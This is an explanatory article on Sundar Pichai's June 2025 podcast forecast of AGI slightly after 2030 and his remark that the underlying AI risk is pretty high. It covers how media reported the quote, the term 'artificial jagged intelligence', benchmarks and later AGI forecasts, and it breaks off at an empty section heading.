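# Sundar Pichai's 2025 forecast of AGI slightly after 2030 and his view of the risk

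## What did Pichai say in June 2025, and how was it reported?

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The company owns Google DeepMind, a laboratory that is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at the level of human experts. In an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast released on 5 June 2025, Pichai told the host, a computer scientist, that he expected AGI to arrive slightly after 2030. He also called the underlying risk of an AI catastrophe "actually pretty high", and added that he had a lot of faith in humanity to rise to the moment.

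The episode, number 471, runs for 2 hours and 18 minutes, according to Metacast's podcast listing *#471* (2025). Most of it covers other topics, such as Pichai's childhood in Chennai, his leadership style and the future of Google's search engine. The two forecasts take up about seven minutes in total, and neither was a prepared statement. Pichai had described "micro kitchen" conversations at Google, informal talks about the future of AI with colleagues such as Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Fridman then brought up both AGI and catastrophe as further "kitchen" questions. Pichai answered informally and often restarted his sentences, and one restart has left it unclear on the podcast's own website whether he called the risk high.

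### The question about AGI

Fridman defined the terms, and Pichai never replaced his definitions. At 38:07 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman loosely defined AGI as "human expert level at a lot of the main fields of pursuit". This requires matching experts rather than average people, but not in every main field. He defined artificial superintelligence (ASI) as "what AGI becomes, presumably quickly, by being able to self-improve", until it far exceeds human intelligence across the same fields. He then asked Pichai when AGI would come and whether 2030 was possible.

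Before giving a date, Pichai introduced another term, "artificial jagged intelligence" (AJI), for the present stage, in which AI makes dramatic progress but still fails at some easy things. He remarked that "we constantly move the line of what it means to be AGI". He saw "glimpses" of AGI in a Waymo, one of Alphabet's driverless taxis, making its way through a San Francisco crowd, and in Astra, a Google assistant that answers questions about the user's surroundings. Other behaviour showed him that AGI was obviously still far off. He almost felt that the term didn't matter, but he did "strongly feel" that by 2030 progress would be dramatic and people would be dealing with its good and bad consequences "in a big way".

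Pichai then gave the date twice. The first time, he had just joked that Gemini, Google's AI model, might settle the argument, and he asked himself whether "the AI" would "think it has reached AGI by 2030". He answered that "we will just fall short of that timeline", which, taken alone, could almost be a remark about a chatbot's opinion of itself. The second time, he was clearly talking about when AGI would arrive. He recalled that DeepMind's people had talked in 2010 of AGI taking twenty years, then said he didn't think "we'll quite get there by 2030" and "my sense is it's slightly after that". He was evidently surer of the dramatic progress than of the date, and he stressed again that the definition didn't matter. By 41:58 he had moved on to labelling AI-made video.

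### The question about doom

At 44:34, Fridman raised what he called an even more ridiculous concept, p(doom), which he defined as the probability that AGI and then ASI "might destroy all of human civilization". The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the online rationalist community. People who use it differ over what counts as doom, when it would have to happen by, and whether the figure assumes that somebody builds AGI. Fridman set no time limit, put his own p(doom) at about 10%, and asked for Pichai's.

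Pichai talked for about a minute and a half and gave no number for p(doom). He said he had always felt that people had to think actively about the risks of AI and work "very, very hard" to make it turn out well. He said a leader who aligns the incentives of a large organisation can achieve pretty much anything, but humanity as a whole is much harder to organise. Still, he thought that if p(doom) "is actually high", everyone would at some point line up to bring it down, which gave the danger "a self-modulating aspect". This led him to the sentence that journalists picked up. In the full passage of the official transcript, he says he is "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios", thinks "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and has "a lot of faith in humanity" to meet the moment.

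Fridman told Pichai this was well put and did not ask for a figure again. He then raised the probability of doom without AI and suggested that AI might save civilisation from other threats, and Pichai agreed.

Fridman gave the only probability in the exchange. But Xony's *Sundar Pichai on Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an unsigned summary page, gives "around 10%" as Pichai's own estimate. A volunteer-edited online table of about forty people's p(doom) values correctly lists Fridman at 10%, with the date of the interview, and has no row for Pichai. A vague estimate would not necessarily have excluded him, since the table lists both Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at "more than 0%".

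### One sentence in two versions

The podcast's transcript page gives two contradictory versions of Pichai's sentence about the risk. In the opening highlights, at 1:38, he expresses optimism and then says "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which, read literally, denies that the risk is high. The full passage, about 44 minutes later, does not include the words "but that doesn't mean", so in that version he affirms that the risk is high. Both versions transcribe the same stretch of speech, so one of them must be wrong. According to a notice at the top of the page, a human produced the transcript and it may contain errors.

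In Speak AI's *#471*, an unedited machine transcript of the audio, Pichai says "I will I I I think I'm optimistic" and then "but that doesn't mean". CEOInterviews.AI's *#471* (2026), also a machine transcript, has the same four words in the same place. The episode page of the Lex Fridman Podcast puts the p(doom) chapter at 50:11, but the transcripts' timestamps run about five and a half minutes later because the audio edition starts with adverts.

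Neither transcript is reliable in detail. Speak AI's software turned "p(doom)" into "freedom" at one point and "high" into "ai" at another. CEOInterviews.AI attributes some of Fridman's lines to Pichai, leaves out the closing remark about faith in humanity, and dates the interview to July 2026. But their errors differ, so one is probably not a copy of the other, and their agreement is good evidence that Pichai said the four words. Whoever made the official transcript seems to have kept them in the highlight but cut them from the full passage, along with many "you knows" and repetitions.

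Pichai almost certainly wasn't denying that the risk was high. People say "I'm optimistic, but that doesn't mean..." to stop listeners from concluding that the risk is low. He had no need to deny that it was high, because nobody would infer that from his optimism. His next words fit this reading, since faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment" makes little sense if he sees no serious danger.

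Pichai most likely made a false start. He began "but that doesn't mean", perhaps intending to say "the risk is low", then dropped it and started again with "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He may instead have left out a negative (as in "that doesn't mean I don't think..."), but the meaning would be the same. A pause after "mean" in the recording would support the false start, but a written transcript can't show a pause.

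### What the reports did with it

The best-known version of the quotation has an ellipsis at this point. It appeared on 16 June 2025 in *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the American news site Axios, in which Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei asked what would follow if the people who warn about AI were right. They quoted Pichai as optimistic, "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The official transcript has no "but" at that point in the full passage, while the highlight and the two machine transcripts do, so Allen and VandeHei presumably started from the longer wording and cut "that doesn't mean I think". The cut is defensible because it gives the meaning he most probably intended, but their readers could not have guessed that the missing words, taken literally, reverse the sentence's meaning.

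Otherwise the column treats him fairly. Allen and VandeHei reported his argument that a rising danger would make humanity rally against it, and they attributed the 10% figure to Fridman. A few lines later they were less careful, writing that "the very makers of AI" see a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance of human extinction. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had given odds in roughly that range, but Pichai had given none.

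Three months later, on 17 September, Axios reused the shortened quotation in *Amodei on AI*, as background to Amodei's statement that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". This time it left out Pichai's argument about humanity rallying, so nothing explained how he could be both optimistic and worried.

A bigger change came when the quotation passed from Axios to the technology site Windows Central. Kevin Okemwa's article there credited Axios and printed the quotation accurately, ellipsis included. But its headline, which begins *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom*, calls that probability "pretty high" and says Pichai is banking on humanity to rally against "the imminent catastrophe". When Fridman asked for the probability that AI destroys civilisation, Pichai said he was optimistic. He called the "underlying" risk pretty high, which in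 context most naturally means the danger before people do anything about it. The headline therefore applies "pretty high" to the probability he was optimistic about. "Imminent" has no basis in the interview either, since he put no date on any catastrophe.

El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, erred in the opposite direction. Its article correctly attributes the estimate of about 10% to Fridman and gives no figure for Pichai, and it begins by saying that Pichai acknowledged a considerable risk. But it omits his "pretty high" sentence and instead gives a Spanish version of his self-modulating remark, in which he says that if the risk *were* really high, all of humanity would end up aligning to avoid it. The Spanish verb (*fuera*) suggests that the risk is not in fact high. Pichai's English, "if p(doom) is actually high", left the matter open, and a few seconds later he said that the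 underlying risk was high.

The same shift appears in iGotOffer's *Sundar Pichai*, an English-language blog post that quotes him as saying "if p(doom) were really high" and calling the underlying risk "fairly high". It also has "self-regulating" in place of "self-modulating". The wording reads like a translation back into English from a Spanish report, though the post cites no such source.

PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site, reported the interview three days later, before Axios, and quoted "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" word for word. But the article also attributes to Pichai a four-stage mechanism in which higher perceived risk leads to wider concern, then international cooperation, then faster safety research, and finally lower actual risk. It says that his optimism "draws support" from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the COVID-19 vaccines and the arms control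 that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. None of this is in his answer. His only comparison was with running a large organisation, which he made partly to say how much harder humanity is to organise. He improvised the answer in ninety seconds, but a reader of PPC Land would think he had a worked-out theory based on historical cases.

Many other reports left out the remark. On 17 June, the day after the Axios column, the technology site eWeek published a follow-up on what AI leaders think of p(doom), Megan Crouse's (2025) *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*. It discussed Altman, Amodei, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella but did not mention Pichai.

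Writers who specialise in AI risk seem not to have commented on it either, and most of the coverage repeated or reworded the quotation without asking whether its reasoning was sound. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #120*, his roundup of the following week's AI news, noted Google's newest Gemini model and listed half a dozen recent interviews and talks, including ones by the OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, but not Pichai's. *AI Accelerates*, a YouTube commentary from the day after the release, played a clip from the AGI exchange and discussed the date of "just after 2030", but then turned to AI and unemployment without mentioning the risk.

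## What is "artificial jagged intelligence", and who coined the term?

Pichai used the term artificial jagged intelligence (AJI) for the uneven abilities of AI systems. People's abilities are uneven in familiar ways, so someone who can solve university mathematics problems can also count the letters in a word. But how difficult people find a task is a poor guide to whether an AI system will get it wrong. If tasks were ordered from easiest to hardest for people, a graph of a system's performance would zigzag instead of sloping down.

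Pichai's examples of failure came from language models. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "you can trivially find they make numerical errors", and that counting the R's in "strawberry" seemed to trip up most of them. The usual explanation is that a language model takes in text as chunks of several letters, so the separate letters are not directly in its input. One of his examples of success was a driverless car, the "sometimes impatient" Waymo in the San Francisco crowd.

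So he was partly comparing different machines, since the chatbots that miscounted letters were not the systems driving Waymo's cars. Researchers usually use "jagged" to mean unevenness within a single system. That matters more for AGI, because having one system that drives well and another that writes well is not the same as having one that does both.

### Where the term came from

Pichai said he didn't know who had used AJI first, "maybe Karpathy did". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving work, had popularised the "jagged intelligence" part of the phrase. In a social media post headed *Jagged Intelligence* on 25 July 2024, he called it "the word I came up with" for the strange fact that the best language models could solve complex maths problems and still "struggle with some very dumb problems". One model had wrongly answered which of 9.11 and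 9.9 is bigger. Others made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe. ChatGPT-4o found two r's in "barrier", which has three, a mistake nearly the same as Pichai's strawberry example.

But the word "jagged" was already in use. O'Toole (2026) describes the exchange in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Three minutes after Karpathy's post, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, replied that he and his co-authors had called this the "jagged frontier" of AI a year earlier. Twenty minutes later Karpathy wrote that he was "really doubting" himself and that maybe he had come across it. O'Toole concludes that the paper by Mollick and his co-authors probably inspired Karpathy's phrase, which is plausible, though Karpathy said only that it might have.

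That paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues, reported a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 realistic tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks the model can do well and tasks it can't, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it. Models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so the results are dated, but they show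 why the unevenness matters to users, since the same tool can improve their work on some tasks and make it worse on others.

Pichai's interview with Fridman is the earliest known use of the abbreviation AJI, but he may not have coined it. He asked Fridman "Have you heard AJI", as if he had picked up the term somewhere, and earlier use in conversation at Google would have left no public record. Similar phrases were already in circulation. In April, six weeks before the interview, Willison (2025) quoted Mollick as saying that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI". Salesforce had also published a set of easy questions under the heading of jagged intelligence. In one, a man must take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river in a boat that has room for all three. Two leading reasoning models gave the traditional riddle's solution of several trips, although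 one trip would be enough.

TechRounder is therefore wrong to say that AJI was "coined by Google CEO Sundar Pichai", who disclaimed credit for the term when he used it. Business Insider's June 2025 article, *AI leaders have a new term for the fact that their models are not always so intelligent*, was more careful and quoted his guess about Karpathy. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, credits Karpathy with "jagged intelligence", which is fair for the two-word phrase. The abbreviation had appeared in economics by January 2026. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats AJI as an existing term and credits Karpathy in a footnote.

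### Why jaggedness makes AGI hard to date

Hassabis went further than Pichai and treated the unevenness as a reason not to call these systems AGI. Two months after Pichai's interview, he discussed it on Google's own podcast, in Google AI: Release Notes' *Demis Hassabis on shipping momentum, better evals and world models* (2025). A Gemini model had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet it could still make mistakes in school maths. According to The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said it shouldn't be so easy for an average person to "find a trivial flaw in the system". In passages Gallardo quotes from the episode, Hassabis names consistency as one of the things these systems lack for "full AGI". He did not claim to have coined the phrase either. In a later interview, which Versolexis transcribes, he said "sometimes people call it" jagged intelligences.

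AGI's arrival date can change by years depending on whether the definition requires consistency. In a hypothetical example, a system has scores in five fields, where 100 is the level of a human expert, and every score rises by 7 points a year.

| Field | 2025 | 2029 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 123 | 165 |
| Programming | 90 | 118 | 160 |
| Writing | 80 | 108 | 150 |
| Visual perception | 65 | 93 | 135 |
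| Learning from experience | 30 | 58 | 100 |
| **Average** | **72** | **100** | **142** |

In the table, AGI arrives in 2029 if it means expert level on average and in 2035 if it means expert level in the weakest field. Fridman's definition, expert level in "a lot of" the main fields, gives 2028 if three of the five fields count as "a lot" and 2030 if it takes four. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether AGI comes before 2030, and Pichai gave his date without choosing among these definitions.

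The average reaches 100 so early because surplus points in mathematics make up for missing points elsewhere. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by capping the score in each area. It defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", a lower bar than Fridman's expert, and divides human cognition into ten areas, following a standard theory from intelligence testing. Each area is worth at most 10%, and AGI means 100%, so a system needs full marks in every area. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

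Even with a cap, an average can make an unfinished system look closer to the goal than it is. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that excellence in one area does not make up for having no memory, and rescored the same results with a family of stricter averages. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p). When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest one counts. Averaged over values of p from −1 to 1, GPT-5 drops from 58% (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. The exact results depend on arbitrary choices, such as the range of p and the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for a zero. But GPT-5's weak spot clearly matters a great deal under any rule that doesn't let a high score in mathematics offset a low one in memory. Both papers'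 ten-area scores stop at GPT-5, which is far behind the models of December 2026, so 57% is little guide to how close AI is to AGI now.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, part of Pichai's company, argue that a system's progress towards AGI is set by the floor of its general capability, meaning its weakest area. They note that a system could match humans on average and still have a very unhuman profile of abilities. Yet they expect that very jagged systems might transform society long before the floor reaches AGI. That fits Pichai's remark that the term almost didn't matter.

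### How uneven are models now?

Jaggedness can shrink, and Morris and colleagues propose an index to measure it. They express each score as a distance from the human average, in standard deviations, and then measure how widely those distances spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model when Pichai gave the interview, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, so its index was 1.50. The index for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.91, mostly because it had caught up on the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to draw conclusions from, and the researchers offer them only as a worked example.

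Models have since mostly overcome a larger weakness. Fortune (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as a reasoning test in which AI agents must explore unfamiliar environments, work out the goal and keep learning over many steps. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from the same month, quotes the organisers' results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The 30-point difference suggests that part of any model's apparent weakness may come from the setup around it.

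The best models still sometimes get easy questions wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions for *Humanity’s First Exam*, a Google benchmark published on 24 November, modelling them on AI blunders that people had shared on social media. The questions come in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them scored 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

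Much of that drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, will give four correct answers in a row only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, since a long job gives it many chances to make a mistake. But the questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an opening question for a family only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, so everyday failure rates should be lower.

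Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less there than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The gap between people and models was widest in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose 85 questions require looking around an image repeatedly, for instance to count its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Those results date from July, and both models now have successors, so the gap may have narrowed.

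Users may also encounter more failures than they would expect from an average score. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous ones of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on dangerous spans. Doubling the number of supports halves every span but leaves that 80% unchanged. In his model, AI can improve everywhere and stay just as uneven in relative terms. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 were less uniform, since they came in an area where models had been exceptionally weak.

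Pichai's strawberry question is probably no longer a good example, because models that reason in steps can spell out the word and count the R's. The errors that remain on Humanity's First Exam are mostly about images. Numerical errors have become rarer but still occur. Basic arithmetic supplies only 3 of the exam's 136 families, but the selection rule means that at least one of the five models still got simple sums wrong this spring. For the leading models, the steam on the coffee mugs would be a more current example.

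## When did Pichai expect AGI, and how does the date look now?

Pichai made two forecasts in one answer. He was surer that by 2030, with or without AGI, progress would be dramatic and people would be dealing with its consequences "in a big way". Most of that had already happened by December 2026. He also expected AGI slightly after 2030. That forecast is still open, but the date now looks more likely to be too late than too early, unless AGI means a system with no serious gaps.

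### Where the date came from

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Pichai reached his date without an explicit calculation, starting from DeepMind's 20-year timeframe from 2010, which points to 2030. He then mentioned Google Brain, Google's own research group, whose neural network could recognise a cat by 2012, and Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. "We all talked about couple decades," he said. Two decades from those years would be 2032 and 2034, so "slightly after" 2030 is about the same as the old estimate.

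AGI has a reputation for always being twenty years away, so it counts in the estimate's favor that he hadn't had to push it back much after fifteen years of work. But DeepMind's founders made the estimate before anyone had built a large language model, so it may be partly luck that it has changed so little.

Pichai had better evidence about the near term, but it gives little support for a date five or six years off. A few minutes earlier, he had told Fridman that he saw "significant headroom" in every part of model-building, from the first training run to the time a model spends reasoning about an answer. He said computing power was the main limit, and he felt that the year ahead would bring a lot of progress.

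This was still more hopeful than what he had said in December 2024. At the New York Times DealBook Summit, he said of the coming year that "the low-hanging fruit is gone" and that the next stage would need deeper breakthroughs. He was also more guarded with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) dates to 5 June, the day Fridman's episode came out. He told her that AI might hit a temporary plateau and that nobody could say for sure whether the industry was on a path to AGI. He had described riding in a Waymo to Fridman as a glimpse of AGI, but when Chang asked whether he had come in one, he said Waymo was still working on getting its cars to drive safely on freeways.

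### What it would take to settle it

Pichai's dated forecast can't be judged right or wrong at a set time because it has no definition of AGI and no end year. It also has no probability.

Assuming "slightly after" 2030 means 2031 to 2033, Pichai is wrong if AGI arrives before 2031 or after 2033. A generous listener might allow him until 2035.

Pichai gave no probability, so nobody can say how wrong his forecast would be if AGI didn't arrive in those three years. One forecaster might put an 80% chance on them and another only 30%, with the rest spread over later decades, and both could honestly say, as Pichai did, "my sense is it's slightly after that". The Brier score, a standard way of marking forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0. If AGI doesn't arrive in those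 years, the first forecaster scores 0.64 and the second 0.09. If it does, they score 0.04 and 0.49.

How accurate Pichai's date looks depends mostly on the definition of AGI. Fridman's definition requires expert-level ability in "a lot of" the main fields. If Pichai's date is wrong under that definition, it is most likely too late. AI systems now prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and they write most of Google DeepMind's production code. If three or four such fields count as "a lot", a judge could well conclude before 2031 that AGI has arrived, and some would say so today.

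Pichai has since given a stricter definition. In May 2026, he told Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's Decoder podcast, that he and Hassabis had come to agree on it. According to PPC Land (2026), they mean a system that can comprehensively perform the wide range of cognitive tasks a person can, at a comparable level, and Google is working on a formal public statement of the definition. It is easier to meet than Fridman's in one respect, because it requires human rather than expert performance, but "comprehensively" allows few gaps. A system that outdid experts in mathematics, programming and law but couldn't learn a new job over several weeks would not qualify, though it might under Fridman's definition.

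Under the stricter definition, the date may well depend on when AI can learn on the job. In Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, Hassabis says that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet". If researchers solve this problem around 2030 and need a year or two to build the solution into general systems, Pichai's window would be about right. They could also solve it next year, or find it much harder than they expect. Past progress is a poor guide to the timing, because a missing method can turn up at any time.

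Google co-founder Sergey Brin may want the definition of AGI to also require handling physical objects as well as people do. Liang (2026), in *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*, reports that at a Silicon Valley event in June, Brin described an emerging debate over the definition. With that requirement, AGI's arrival would depend on robotics too, and even 2033 could be early.

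### Has Pichai changed his mind?

"Slightly after" 2030 seems to be the only date Pichai has given publicly, although he has had several occasions to replace it.

Patel asked Pichai about AGI in terms of three to five years, and Pichai declined to name a year. PPC Land attributes that range to Pichai, but it came from Patel's question. Pichai answered that in three years the AGI label would make no difference, because the systems would be very powerful by then and people had to prepare for them. He had told Fridman almost exactly the same thing a year earlier, when he also preferred an undated forecast to a dated one.

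Pichai's other statements in 2026 were mostly about nearer concerns. Southern (2026), in *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*, reports that he named coding as an area to improve on Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call in July. In August, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close at hand (Fortune, 2026). Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis dedicate himself to "shaping the future of AGI" (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Pichai would be unlikely to reorganise his laboratory's leadership around AGI if he thought it was decades away, but his remark is compatible with a date of 2028 or 2033.

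In the autumn Pichai gave a long interview to the Big Technology Podcast. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) summarises the interview. Its introduction lists computing power, agents, AI-written code, safety standards and data centres in space among the subjects, but no date for AGI.

### What his colleagues expect

Pichai's date was close to his colleagues' views at the time. In May 2025, about two weeks before the podcast came out, Brin and Hassabis were asked at Google's developer conference, I/O, whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin said before and Hassabis said just after. Pichai's answer matches Hassabis's, but the two discuss the subject regularly, so it shouldn't count as a second independent estimate.

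Hassabis also gave a probability, which Pichai never did. Five days after the podcast, Wilkins (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* that Hassabis saw a 50% chance of AGI within the next five to ten years. That forecast is less definite than "just after 2030" suggests, because it leaves an even chance that AGI takes longer.

Hassabis has since moved his date earlier. In June 2026 he predicted AGI around 2030, give or take a year. By October he was saying it was two to three years away, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), an account of a Wall Street Journal profile. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said.

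| Who | When | AGI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Brin | May 2025 | Before 2030 |
| Hassabis | May 2025 | Just after 2030 |
| Pichai | June 2025 | Slightly after 2030 |
| Hassabis | June 2025 | 50% chance within 5 to 10 years (by 2030 to 2035) |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | In 2 to 3 years (late 2028 to late 2029) |

Kanchwala reports that Hassabis still defines AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, so his earlier date does not obviously come from a weaker definition. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Few human experts would pass this test. If Hassabis is right, AGI will arrive more than a year before Pichai's assumed window begins, even under a demanding definition. But he runs research at a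 company that profits from excitement about AI, and his forecast has moved by a year or more within months, so it could move back.

In April 2025, two months before Pichai's forecast, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which is about AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030. This was a planning assumption, and it doesn't conflict with Pichai's forecast, because someone who thinks AGI will probably come in 2032 should still prepare for it to come in 2029.

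Outside Google, estimates of when AGI will arrive range from about now to the middle of the century. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Forbes in February 2026 that his company had basically built AGI or come very close, but later said he had meant this spiritually, not literally. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives median forecasts of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records.

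Those medians can't be compared directly with Pichai's date, because the institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, which is far broader than Fridman's "a lot of" fields. Slow progress in a single profession could delay the date by decades. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics. Still, the question assumed that the milestone would come this century, so the medians would be later if they reflected any doubt about that. The survey is a reason to think the last gaps may take much longer to close than the first ones did.

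### Is progress speeding up?

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, a forecast based on the pace of 2025 will put AGI too late. The laboratories' reports differ on whether this has happened.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

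A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running Google DeepMind from Hassabis, seemed to contradict this. He said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Both accounts could be true if the change was very recent, or if AI helped engineers finish models sooner without making each one a bigger advance. The October report is better evidence about capability because it rests on a measured trend and was less flattering for Google to publish.

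The strongest evidence of acceleration concerns Anthropic, a competitor of Google. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

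A doubling in the speed of progress would bring Pichai's date forward by about three years. The middle of his assumed window, mid-2032, was seven years away when he spoke. If progress ran at the old speed until the end of 2025, about six and a half years' worth remained. At twice the speed, that would take three and a quarter years, so AGI would arrive in spring 2029, inside Hassabis's latest range. This assumes that every laboratory has sped up as much as Anthropic and that every ability AGI needs improves at the doubled rate. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, which don't include learning continuously from messy experience. The calculation therefore applies better to Fridman's definition than to the one Pichai shares with Hassabis.

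Progress has been most spectacular in mathematics, where problems are unusually well specified. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse*. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI followed in November, and OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, came on 4 December.

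Pichai had apparently not expected this so soon. According to PPC Land, he acknowledged in May that machines had yet to make genuinely novel discoveries without human prompting. People still chose the autumn's problems, so the discoveries may not count as unprompted, but their novelty is no longer in doubt. The results put AI above expert level in one main field of human pursuit. They show much less about medicine, management or law, where no proof checker can verify a system's answer within minutes.

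### The forecast that has already come true

Success in a few fields is enough to meet Pichai's undated forecast. Solving several of the best-known problems in mathematics within one autumn is dramatic progress by any ordinary standard. The forecast was vague, but a plateau lasting until 2030 would have proved it wrong. In the same week, Pichai told Chang that a temporary plateau was possible.

The consequences have arrived too, though it is harder to judge whether they have arrived "in a big way". Mathematicians felt them almost at once. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), and about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October.

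Another example is Google's own search engine, which now puts AI-written answers above many of its links. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, found that these answers cut clicks to websites by 34.5% in April 2025 and by 58% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. The magazine publisher Condé Nast has told its teams to plan as if search traffic did not exist. Pichai replied to Patel that publishers now get readers from many more sources and that the remaining clicks are of better quality, a claim that independent researchers have repeatedly disputed. He said the public's anxiety about AI made sense: "I don't think humans are evolved for processing this much change."

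## Why did he call the risk high and stay optimistic, and does the reasoning hold?

Pichai's two statements are compatible if "underlying risk" means the danger before people respond to it and his optimism is about the danger that remains afterwards. His argument gives some reason to expect a response, but much less reason to expect that it will come in time and work. By December 2026, public and industry concern had grown, roughly as he predicted, but governments and companies had not agreed on any binding limit.

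### The argument

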